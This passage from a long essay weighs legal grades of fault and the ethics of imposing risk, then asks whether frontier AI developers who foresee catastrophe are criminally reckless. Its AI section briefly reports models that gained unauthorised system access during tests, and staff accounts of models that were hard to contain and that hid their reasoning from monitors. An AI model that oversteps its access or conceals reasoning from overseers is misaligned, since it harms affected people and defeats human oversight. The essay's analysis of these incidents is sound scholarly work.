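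The choice between these methods hardly matters on the single scale if the company only wants to make money, because the expected harm is far too large on all of them. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, the choice could decide whether the risk counts at all. On Johnson's approach, the director cannot avoid the problem by believing the more reassuring expert, because the circumstances known to her include a serious expert's estimate of 1 in 10. But Alexander and Ferzan would have to clear her if she sincerely believed the lower figure and had a good enough reason to run a risk of that size.

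Disagreement between experts helps defendants more in criminal trials, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. But prosecutors don't have to prove which expert was right. If two bomb-disposal officers disagree about whether a shell is live, jurors can still be certain that it was reckless to kick it down a crowded street. In Hall's case, the Colorado Supreme Court had no estimate of the odds and relied on his speed, his loss of control and the force of the collision. Jurors can reason like this when they understand how the harm would happen. This is much harder when experts disagree about whether the harm could happen at all, and reasonable doubt is then most likely to lead to an acquittal.

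## Whether the grades refute judging risks by outcomes alone

A court that compares a small chance of catastrophe with a large chance of one death is weighing possible outcomes by their probabilities. Judging risks by outcomes alone would require nothing more, but legal blame also depends on what the person intended and knew. Some critics think this shows that the morality of a risk depends on more than outcomes and their probabilities.

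### The mixture appraisal problem

Moral theories are easiest to apply when we know what an act will lead to. Killing a pedestrian is wrong and driving home without incident is fine, but it is harder to judge a drive that has a 1-in-100 chance of killing a pedestrian and otherwise ends without incident. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this the mixture appraisal problem, which is how to judge an act that could lead to several outcomes, each with some probability, based on how we judge those outcomes when they are certain. He notes in *Difficulties for Moral Theories* that only a few people have tried to apply moral theories systematically to risk.

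One way to judge a risk is by what actually happens. According to *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, act consequentialism requires people to choose the act that will have the best consequences. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds and only actual consequences matter, she did the right thing, which Hansson finds implausible. This standard also can't guide her decision, because she must make it before she knows the outcome.

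The usual way to judge a risk is to calculate its expected harm, weighting each outcome by its probability. Moral philosophers assign values to the outcomes, and decision theorists do the calculation. Hansson thinks this leaves out too much. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), he compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one without checking whether anyone is below. If each throw has a 1-in-100 chance of killing a person, the outcomes and probabilities are the same, but only the first thrower is trying to hit someone.

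The arithmetic also leaves out consent and who imposes the risk on whom. An organiser does something obviously wrong if he secretly exposes a climber to a 1-in-100 chance of death so that he can collect a $1 million prize, though she would do nothing obviously wrong by accepting the same risk to win the prize herself.

Hansson considers the reply that outcomes can include states of mind, so that a stranger being killed by someone who wanted him dead is a different and worse outcome than his dying in an accident. Hansson answers that this still leaves out the morality of taking the risk, which is not a property of any single outcome. An outcome theorist could add "someone tried to kill him" even to the outcome in which the brick misses. But then every outcome includes a description of the whole act, and the theory no longer rules anything out. Outcome-based appraisal is worth arguing about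 only if it means judging an act by what may happen to people as a result of it.

Some of Hansson's other objections apply only to people who add up expected harm. Such people cannot prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die, because the second risk involves half as many expected deaths. Someone who particularly fears large disasters might have this preference while still judging by outcomes and probabilities, but with different weights.

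Another of Hansson's cases is about fairness. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the manager must release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still choose this rather than sacrifice one man. Many people would disagree. They might find it much easier to send the repairman if he volunteered, so the case is arguably more about consent than fairness.

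### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson would start instead from the person in danger. He proposes that everyone has a right not to have other people expose them to a risk of harm, and that we should ask when someone may override this right, a question he calls the exemption problem. The right cannot be absolute, or nobody could drive in a town where anyone else lived. It is also difficult to exempt every risk below some fixed probability. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that, in traditional views of rights, stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. If even a tiny harm can violate a right, it is hard to see why a tiny probability of harm could not.

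Hansson develops his answer by correcting simpler ones. If any greater benefit could justify a risk, a factory could poison its neighbours for the sake of customers elsewhere. Requiring the greater benefit to go to the person exposed would let a pedestrian forbid every car journey that was no use to her. Drivers can reply that they all gain from being allowed to endanger one another, but this covers only people who impose the same kind of risk on each other. Hansson also wants to allow more complicated exchanges. For example, a woman may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, but use the product of a distant factory whose neighbours buy from the one near her.

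He then adds a requirement of justice, because a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were barely better off than they would be outside it. His final rule is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Ordinary driving and ambulances that run red lights probably pass this test. Driving with failing brakes to save a taxi fare does not, because a system that allowed it would leave nearly everyone worse off. But applying the test requires comparing the system's risks and benefits for each person in it, so Hansson still needs outcomes and probabilities. His rule also forbids shooting at a stranger and driving with bad brakes for the same reason, and it doesn't treat either as worse than the other. The rule helps to decide who may impose a risk on whom, but it does not explain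 why the law treats purpose as more blameworthy than recklessness.

### The argument from law

The law's grades suggest a more direct argument against outcome-based appraisal:

1. Two acts can have the same expected harm.
2. The law grades some such acts differently.
3. This grading tracks a real moral difference between the acts.
4. Therefore, expected outcomes do not exhaust the moral appraisal of an act.

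The shooter and the two motorists with bad brakes each expose a stranger to a 1-in-100 chance of death. Their cases seem to establish the first two premises.

Whether their expected harm is equal depends on how we measure the risk. In *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, Placani and Broadhead (2021) describe John threatening Mary with a knife. Mary is 34, has haemophilia and is trained in jujitsu. The chance that John will harm her is very high if we treat her as a typical haemophiliac, lower if we treat her as a typical woman of 34, and lower still if we treat her as a typical jujitsu master. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Placani and Broadhead suggest avoiding it by using John's own estimate of the danger, though they would also ask whether a reasonable person would have shared it.

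The argument is much narrower if risk is measured by people's own estimates. The driver who never checked his brakes saw almost no danger, so an outcome theorist can blame him less than the driver who knew about her brakes, using only outcomes and probabilities. The theorist will struggle to explain why the driver who never checked is at fault at all, and may need a reasonable person's estimate to do so. The line between knowledge and recklessness also depends largely on how likely the person thinks the harm is.

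Purpose is different. The shooter and the driver who knows her brakes are bad both believe they are imposing a 1-in-100 chance of death, but the shooter faces a far longer sentence than the driver, even if the stranger is unhurt. An outcome theorist might say that the shooter's expected harm is greater because he may try again. But he would still be guilty of attempted murder if he had only one bullet and were about to die of an illness, which would remove that difference.

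Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because the law is a poor authority on moral differences. The Code arguably gives luck too much weight, and English judges abandoned their own definition of recklessness after two decades. Someone who thinks the law is wrong about luck can't just assume it is right about purpose. The premise needs support from our own judgment that the shooter did something worse than the driver. Most people probably share that judgment, so outcome theorists have to accommodate it or explain it away.

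### Judging acts and judging agents

The best-known reply comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. Someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if he only hopes to be paid. Similarly, an outcome theorist could say that the shooter's act and the driver's act were equally wrong, but that the shooter is a worse person. Premise 3 would then be false, because the moral difference would be between the people, not their acts.

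But Mill also held that the morality of an action "depends entirely upon the intention", meaning what the person wills to do, whereas a motive is the feeling that makes him will it. When a clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, asked about a tyrant who saves an enemy from drowning in order to torture him, Mill answered in a footnote that the rescue was only the first step of a far more atrocious act. The law's grades also mostly concern intention and awareness. A son who kills his father out of pity and one who kills for the inheritance both act purposely, though their motives differ. The shooter's purpose is an intention in Mill's sense, so Mill's remark about motives does not cover it.

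*Mill's Intentions and Motives* (Ridge 2002) calls Mill's position initially puzzling, because one would expect a utilitarian to treat motives and intentions alike, since either might affect the consequences. One possible explanation is that we can predict from the tyrant's intention what will happen next, so the torture counts among the outcomes of the rescue. But once we know the odds, the dying shooter's intention doesn't help us predict what will happen. An outcome theorist who wanted to use Mill's distinction here would have to redraw it, so that an intention that makes no difference to what is likely to happen counts only toward judging the agent.

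In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, the law professor Paul Robinson (2003) draws a similar distinction within criminal law, between rules for citizens about which risks they may take and rules for courts about whether a particular offender deserves to be convicted. He complains that the Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence mix the two. Suppose a man creates a forbidden risk, but a jury acquits him because he had just had a heart attack and could not be expected to notice the risk. Other people may wrongly conclude that the risk itself was acceptable.

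Critics of outcome-based appraisal can use this mixture to support their view. Recklessness and negligence plainly help guide a company that is deciding whether to buy a safety system, which they could not do if they were only measures of blame. In *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law*, Simons distinguishes conduct negligence, which is unreasonably creating a risk, from cognitive negligence, which is unreasonably failing to notice one. Conduct negligence dominates tort law, and a company can be guilty of it however well it understands the danger. The standard therefore governs what people may do as well as whom to blame.

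This is correct, but it helps the critics less than they might hope. The law governs conduct mainly by forbidding unjustifiable risks, and nobody can apply that rule without weighing outcomes. Robinson, who also weighs probability, harm and benefits together, thinks using dynamite may be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. Fairness theorists would object to adding up the benefits across people, and Hansson would ask who receives them, but they would all still need to know what might happen and how likely it is.

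The word "unjustifiable" does not prove outcome theorists right, because their critics may be right about how to do the weighing. But the critics cannot use a standard that depends on outcomes to show that outcomes don't matter. Purpose, the grade that is hardest to explain by outcomes, usually affects only how much we should blame someone for doing what was already forbidden.

### Grading for its good effects

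Outcome theorists can also accept that courts should punish the shooter more, and justify the heavier sentence by what it would achieve. Jeremy Bentham, an earlier utilitarian, provided a basis for this argument in *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act*. When a man robs a traveller, the primary harm falls on the traveller and on people connected with him, such as a son who was expecting some of the money. The secondary harm falls on the wider public. It consists of alarm, the fear people feel when they hear about the robbery, and danger, the increased chance of further robberies by the same man or by others who follow his example.

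Bentham thought this secondary harm depended on the offender's intentions, awareness, motives and disposition. The danger depends on what these really are, and the alarm on what they appear to be. People are more frightened to hear that someone is shooting at strangers than that someone is driving with bad brakes, even if the odds of death are the same. Punishment hurts the offender, but it alarms only people tempted to do the same thing, and does good by restraining them. Bentham can therefore justify a heavier sentence for the shooter without treating purpose, as Posner often does, as a stand-in for probability.

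Suppose the dying shooter fires his only bullet at the stranger on a remote hillside and misses. The stranger notices nothing, and nobody ever finds out. The shooter has caused no alarm and will put nobody else in danger, but most of us would still think worse of him than of the driver. Outcome theorists can say that we have learned from ordinary cases to fear people who try to kill, and that we can't suppress this reaction in an artificial case. They may be right, and then the reaction would be poor evidence for premise 3. But the same explanation could discredit almost any moral judgment that is useful to have, including the judgment that suffering is bad.

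Placani and Broadhead explain the reaction differently. They follow the philosopher Peter Strawson, who connected responsibility with our emotional responses to other people's conduct, such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, we resent an intended risk because it shows contempt for us, or at least indifference to our interests, and not just because it is dangerous.

In Placani and Broadhead's main example, Devin wants to blind his husband, Angel, by putting a chemical in Angel's contact lens solution. In one version, the chemical he finds for sale has a 10% chance of blinding Angel. In the other, he finds one with a 60% chance for the same effort. Placani and Broadhead argue that Devin is equally blameworthy in both, because he makes the same decision each time and would presumably have bought the stronger chemical whenever it was available.

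This is the reverse of the argument from law, because the expected harm differs sixfold while the blame stays the same. Placani and Broadhead acknowledge that it relies on the view that luck does not affect blame. Someone who agrees with Moore that luck can matter may think Devin is worse when he uses the stronger chemical. The example is also only about blame. If the police learned that two men like Devin had each ordered a chemical, and had time to intercept only one parcel, they should stop the one with a 60% chance of blinding somebody, even if they blamed both men equally.

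Placani and Broadhead also note that courts can treat a person's foresight of near-certain harm as evidence that he intended it. This infers a state of mind from a probability, the reverse of Posner's usual inference. It suggests that courts care about intention for its own sake, although an outcome theorist could say that they use both probability and intention to identify dangerous people.

### What is right and who is to blame

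The argument from law can be read as making either a strong claim, that outcomes and their probabilities do not determine what it is right to do, or a weak one, that they do not determine how much someone is to blame.

The argument supports the weak conclusion fairly well. The shooter and the driver knowingly created the same risk, but the shooter seems more blameworthy, even when we remove the effects that Bentham could use to explain the difference. Many outcome theorists could accept this without giving up their view of right and wrong. Mill thought that a utilitarian could care about more in people than whether their actions were right.

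The argument does not establish the strong conclusion. Neither the shooter nor the driver should have acted as they did, and the outcomes are enough to explain why, since each risked a stranger's life for almost nothing. To show that purpose can affect what is right, a critic would need two acts that have the same outcomes and odds and differ only in purpose, where one is permissible and the other is not.

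Suppose an ambulance driver with a dying patient on board sees a man he hates at the crossing. He runs the red light exactly as he would have anyway, but now he also hopes to hit the man. It seems natural to think that he should keep driving and that he is a terrible person. Some philosophers would say that he acts wrongly because he is trying to kill someone, and they could add that he ought to drive on without that aim. But he may be unable to give up that aim in the next few seconds, and the patient needs him to drive on either way.

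Consent better supports the strong conclusion. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation with a 1-in-5 chance of death on a patient who has agreed to it as her best hope of survival. Another surgeon performs the same operation, with the same odds and likely benefit, on a patient who understood all this and refused. Only the first surgeon acted permissibly. Outcome theorists can cite the second patient's distress and the fear that such operations would cause if they became known. But the second operation would still seem wrong if she never woke up and nobody else found out.

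Hansson thinks the arithmetic leaves out this kind of difference. But both surgeons have the same grade of fault, since they had the same purpose and knew the same odds. So the strong conclusion may well be true, but the case for it rests on what people may do to one another without permission, not on the law's ranking of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

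## Whether AI developers who foresee catastrophe are reckless

Leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have often said in public that AI could kill enormous numbers of people. Few defendants leave such a clear record of the risks that worried them. But awareness is only one of the four things prosecutors must prove to show recklessness under the Model Penal Code. American prosecutors do not appear to have charged any developer with recklessness toward humanity as a whole, so there is no verdict on the question.

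### What developers have said about the danger

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known estimate in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", his probability that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, but put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance on their going "really, really well". Two years earlier he told Fortune (2023) that the chance of AI going wrong was maybe 10% or 20%. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has given estimates as high as 20%.

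A 25% chance that everyone dies would amount to 2 billion expected deaths, but Amodei did not say that "really, really badly" meant everyone would die. His figure also covers whatever any developer, government or criminal might do with AI. Prosecutors could use it to show that he takes the danger seriously, but not how much of the danger he thinks his own company creates.

Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, and repeated this in an amended filing on 10 November. Four advocacy groups suing five developers quote that statement in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*,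 along with similar statements from the other companies. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

A defence lawyer would answer that companies selling shares must disclose what could go wrong, however unlikely, and that saying a harm "could" happen does not estimate how likely it is. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 pages and included the danger of losing key staff.

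But Anthropic also disclosed incidents that had already happened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

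These incidents resemble the thirty or so warnings Marjorie Knoller had about her dogs, because the company learned from them that its control was imperfect. The resemblance is limited, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test is much further from killing everyone than a dog that lunges at people is from killing one of them.

Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects developers, because prosecutors will struggle to show that a developer knew what its model would do. But developers know their models are unpredictable. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company grows its models more than it builds them, and that controlling them is very difficult. A developer who releases a model they know they cannot predict, and who thinks it might do something terrible, is aware of a risk.

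### Danger from AI and danger from one model

A developer can believe without contradiction that AI may one day kill everyone and that its next model will not. In his 2023 interview, Amodei said existential risks were "not going to happen tomorrow" and lay at the end of the exponential growth in AI's abilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, but according to the Center for AI Safety he considers current models low-risk.

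The Colorado Supreme Court refused to judge Nathan Hall by the average danger of skiing, and a court should likewise not judge one model by the average danger of AI. This rule worked against Hall, but it would help a developer whose current model is much safer than the models it expects to build later.

Anthropic has argued that its current models are safe in this sense. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it claimed that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning models' tendencies to act against Anthropic's intentions, was low, and that severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly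 because of the models' limited ability to do damage rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For a second review in November, the company gave METR much more of its private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

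These reviews would help Anthropic if prosecutors charged it over the July models, but much less if the charges concerned later ones. If models were safe mainly because they were weak, each increase in their abilities weakens the case that they are safe, and a developer that has read the reviews knows this.

A prosecutor could also treat the whole series of models as one course of conduct, as Pennsylvania judges did when they counted Malone's three pulls of the trigger together. Suppose a developer plans twenty models and thinks there is a 25% chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. If each model carries the same risk, that risk is about 1.4%, which is still 114 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If nearly all the risk comes from the last two models, the first eighteen carry almost no risk themselves.

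On Alexander and Ferzan's view, whether a developer is culpable for its early models depends on whether it believes it can still stop. It has already begun to take the risk if it suspects that competition or debt will push it into building the dangerous models, but not if it is sure it will stop before then. Anthropic told investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, which suggests it is not sure it will stop in time.

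By late 2026, some staff thought the dangerous models already existed. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

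The companies had held these models back, as a careful company would. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic's proposed framework for AI legislation (2026) likewise defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. On that definition, staff fears can be evidence that a company was aware of the risk even if the model is never released.

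### Benefits and safeguards

Whether any of these risks is substantial depends partly on whether courts require a minimum probability. If a risk is substantial, the developer's reasons for taking it determine whether the developer is reckless.

Amodei's 75% chance of a very good outcome is a serious reason. About 60 million people die each year, and AI might help to prevent many of those deaths. But a developer usually has a choice between building a model now and building it later with more safety work, so the benefit to weigh is the benefit of having it sooner. Suppose AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives, and that a year of safety work would halve the chance that the model kills everyone. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the work saves 4 million expected lives and the economists would go ahead without it. If it is 1 in 100, the work saves 40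 million and they would wait. (Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.)

Fairness theorists would find AI easier to defend than the chemical plant, whose neighbours ran the risk and got nothing, because people everywhere may benefit from better medicine. But nobody has asked them whether they would rather wait for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' money against the interests of people the company affects. This lets them give up profit for safety, but it does not mean that the people exposed to the risk have consented to it.

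Developers also point to their safeguards. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it tests its models for dangerous abilities and has a policy on when to slow down or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

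Safeguards reduce the risk and make a gross deviation harder to prove. A developer that is at least as careful as its competitors can argue that it met the industry's standard. Courts can find that a whole industry is careless, but criminal jurors may hesitate to call common practice a gross deviation. A developer still needs to justify the risk that remains after its safeguards.

### A less careful rival

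Anthropic's founders have long given another reason for building a technology they fear. They argue that if a careful company stays out, a less careful one will lead. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that if AI was going to matter so much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it".

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 20% if a careful developer stays out and 15% if it takes part. Taking part then prevents 400 million expected deaths, even though the developer might now be the one to cause the disaster. But if its rivals hurry to stay ahead of it, the chance might rise to 22% instead, and taking part would add 160 million expected deaths. Nobody has good evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

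There are reasons to doubt the more flattering figure. Several developers can each believe they are the careful one, but they cannot all be right. A careful developer must also stay near the front to have any influence, which pushes it to match its rivals' speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. He also concludes that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That fits the belief that stopping alone would just give rivals the lead, but it also fits an ordinary wish to make money.

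Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that voluntary action by companies is not enough and that governments will have to bind everyone to some extent. This is what one would expect from someone who sincerely thought rivals were the obstacle. A developer that blamed its rivals while lobbying against any rule that would bind them would be much less convincing.

"Others would do it anyway" is a weaker argument, because it gives no reason to think the release makes anyone safer. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model on the same day, the outcome is the same whether or not this developer releases its own, so someone who judges by outcomes alone has trouble condemning the release. But the argument is no defense in criminal law, where a hired killer is guilty even if the client had another gunman waiting.

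The excuse is also usually false, because a developer that enters the race rarely replaces a rival. The rival keeps going, so the total risk rises. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought utilitarians would tell George to take the job, overlooking each person's special responsibility for his own actions. His objection applies to AI developers who say they are preventing something worse. But it does not show that they are wrong to take part, because 400 million expected deaths weigh heavily against personal integrity.

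Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code gives a defence to people who break the law because they believe it is necessary to avoid a greater harm. But the defence does not protect them from a charge of recklessness if they were reckless in creating the situation or in deciding that they had to act. A developer that helped to start the race could lose the defence on the first ground. One that joined later might keep it if it had examined the rival argument carefully.

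### When the reasons are sincere but mistaken

Suppose a developer's executives sincerely believe that taking part lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, when the evidence suggests that taking part raises the risk to 22%. Alexander and Ferzan would have to judge the executives by the executives' own estimates, and would probably clear them. Johnson would count only what the executives knew. That includes the fact that they had rivals, but not the claim that taking part made the world safer, which they could not have known because it was false.

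Simons would ask why the developers held the belief. People whose shares are worth billions of dollars if the company keeps going have a strong motive to think it should. Their sincerity is a poor excuse if they never put the argument to anyone who might have refuted it, but if they sought out critics and still got it wrong, they may just have made a hard judgment badly.

Even Alexander and Ferzan would not excuse an executive who accepts that the odds are terrible but sincerely thinks a place in history is worth the risk. Musk came close to giving such a reason when he said that, even if AI was not going to be good, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". But he also said that AI would most likely be good, so the remark does not show that he would take the risk in order to watch what happens.

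### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so prosecutors must prove its awareness through the people who work for it. Under section 2.07 of the Code, a company is usually guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated it. Federal courts are stricter and can hold a company responsible for what an ordinary employee did on its behalf. In 1987 a federal appeals court went further and let jurors combine what different employees of a bank knew.

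Combining what different employees know makes sense when they know facts. If one engineer knows that a model escaped from its test environment and another knows that the same environment will be used for the next model, the company has the information it needs to recognize the danger. Combining employees' fears makes less sense. If a researcher puts the chance of disaster at 10% and a manager puts it at zero, adding their views together doesn't establish what the company believes. And if one employee's worry were enough to make a company aware of a danger, every large company would count as aware of almost every danger.

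The statements of anonymous staff in Mills's November article therefore prove little about what their employers believed. Prosecutors would need to show that the fears reached the people in charge. Several employees complained that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. That complaint might help the executives, because if they did not grasp the danger, they were negligent under the Code, not reckless. They would find it harder to claim ignorance about anything they did after the article came out.

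Statements by chief executives are better evidence because they come from the people who make the decisions, and they also expose those people to personal charges. But blame can fall on someone more junior. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company or its engineers, according to Just Security. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

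### The penalty for candour

Suppose two developers each have a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. One spends heavily on tests, discovers the danger, publishes its estimate and adds safeguards that halve the risk. The other runs no tests. The first developer's model has 4 million fewer expected deaths, but prosecutors can use its website to prove that it knew of the danger, while they may have no such evidence against the second developer.

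The same problem has already appeared in the civil courts. The advocacy groups' complaint uses a Google DeepMind safety paper as evidence against Google, quoting its mention of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic let METR publish its October review without removing anything, so any future prosecutor could quote the review's phrase "far from adequate". Employees who write the next such document will know that lawyers may read it to a jury. Viscusi thought General Motors had stopped studying its ignition switches for much the same reason.

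The law gives some protection to developers who are open about the risks they foresee. Knowing about a risk does not by itself make anyone reckless, and the research that proves a company knew also supports its claim that it took care. Viscusi's mock jurors were more lenient when they heard how similar studies had made cars safer.

A developer that stays silent about the danger may also be less protected from blame than it seems. If it cancels tests because it fears the results, a court could treat its wilful blindness as equivalent to awareness. This requires proof that it suspected the danger, but after so many public warnings from competitors, a frontier developer would struggle to deny having heard of it. Companies that sell shares also have to tell investors about serious risks. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting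 the company's disclosure about the end of civilization.

It is harder to find a developer reckless if it never thought to test, or if its executives have read all the warnings and sincerely consider them science fiction. The table compares how blameworthy three developers whose models are equally dangerous before any safeguards would probably be under the main theories of culpability.

| | Tests, publishes and halves the risk | Cancels tests for fear of the results | Sincerely dismisses the danger |
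|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost (Posner) | At fault only if further precautions were worth their price | At fault, since tests were cheap for the danger involved | At fault for the same reason |
| Fairness (Keating, Ripstein) | Still wrongs people if it could feasibly make them safer | Wrongs them more, as it leaves them in greater danger | Wrongs them as much |
| Conscious choice (Alexander and Ferzan) | Culpable if its reasons, on its own figures, are too weak | Culpable for the risk it suspected | Not culpable |
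| Indifference or inattention (Simons, Hart) | Least culpable | Most culpable | Culpable if it could have seen the danger, or did not care to |

The candid developer could be the most blameworthy of the three only under the theory of conscious choice. Suppose it believes the remaining risk is 1 in 2,000, while the developer that cancelled its tests vaguely suspected a risk of 1 in a million. By their own estimates, the candid developer is running a risk five hundred times larger. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that its reasons may also be better, and that a company that hides from test results usually suspects more than it admits. But under their theory, a developer is still safer from blame if it thinks the danger is small, and it can more easily keep thinking so if nobody in the company checks.

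### Why nobody has charged a developer with endangerment

Reckless endangerment seems to be the only charge that could be brought before a catastrophe, because it doesn't require injury. Walen thinks the state should usually wait for harm to occur, but nobody could hold a trial after an extinction.

Prosecutors would still face serious problems. The usual cases involve people who fire guns into the air, flee from the police at high speed or build with bad materials, and jurors know how these acts kill because they have killed before. To convict a developer over a speculative catastrophe, jurors would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a model might gain certain abilities, turn them against people and defeat every safeguard, though this has not happened and experts disagree about whether it could. They would also have to be sure that the benefits did not justify the risk, even though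 their own government was buying the same technology and legislators had not forbidden it.

A conviction would achieve little, because the Code's maximum sentence of one year suits a person who endangers a few others. A prosecutor could much more easily charge a developer with creating an ordinary danger, such as by selling a hospital a model that the developer knew would tamper with medical records. The jury could then follow each step from the model to a patient's death.

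### A crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes an international crime called "postericide", which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. On her account, humanity is near extinction when a process is under way that would quickly deplete the population or kill everyone if it continued. A person commits postericide by starting or worsening such a process.

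She compares the crime to drunk driving. Prosecutors need only show that a driver was over the limit, not that he nearly hit someone, because drunk driving is a dangerous type of conduct. Similarly, they would have to show that a defendant's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction process. Usually only a state or a large company could engage in such conduct, but international courts try individuals, so they would need rules to decide which leaders to hold responsible.

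McKinnon thinks international criminal law exists to protect people from violence, hunger and the collapse of the institutions that keep them safe, and a world near extinction would deprive nearly everyone of that security. Her case does not rest on the loss of future generations or of human progress. She also draws on Duff, who sees criminal trials as a way for a community to call its members to account, and on this view people who endanger humanity should answer to it.

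The proposal would be a large change, because international criminal law has no crime of endangerment and McKinnon notes that its offences require intention. The Promise Institute at UCLA describes a separate campaign, already under way, to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, the fifth offence on the International Criminal Court's list.

Postericide probably would not cover AI developers currently. McKinnon's two main examples are about the climate: a president who wrecks an international agreement, and a company whose scheme to cool the planet collapses. She adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's view that people should act against a massive danger without knowing its exact probability if prevention is affordable, the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are building up. A developer would contest the requirement about the mechanism, because McKinnon lists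 AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence and reliable theory. The comparison with drunk driving has the same weakness, because legislators had evidence from thousands of deaths when they set the alcohol limit.

Many developers would also not count as reckless on McKinnon's account, which describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. The Code instead leaves jurors to judge whether the danger is permissible. Executives who sincerely believe they are keeping a worse company out of the lead do not think they are doing anything impermissible, so by her definition they would not be reckless even if they were wrong.

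McKinnon acknowledges that the law might backfire. The people it threatened would mostly be rich and powerful, and they might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, which could make extinction more likely. This is a particular concern for AI, because outsiders learn about the most dangerous models largely from what developers and their staff choose to disclose.

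## Which grade of fault should make AI developers liable

Courts are unlikely to convict a developer of endangering humanity, so most of the current debate is about civil liability. If an AI model causes a disaster, its victims might have to prove that the developer was reckless or negligent, or only that the model caused the harm. American legislators, scholars and campaigners have proposed rules of all three kinds, and one scholar has proposed a new crime.

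### A shield for everything short of recklessness

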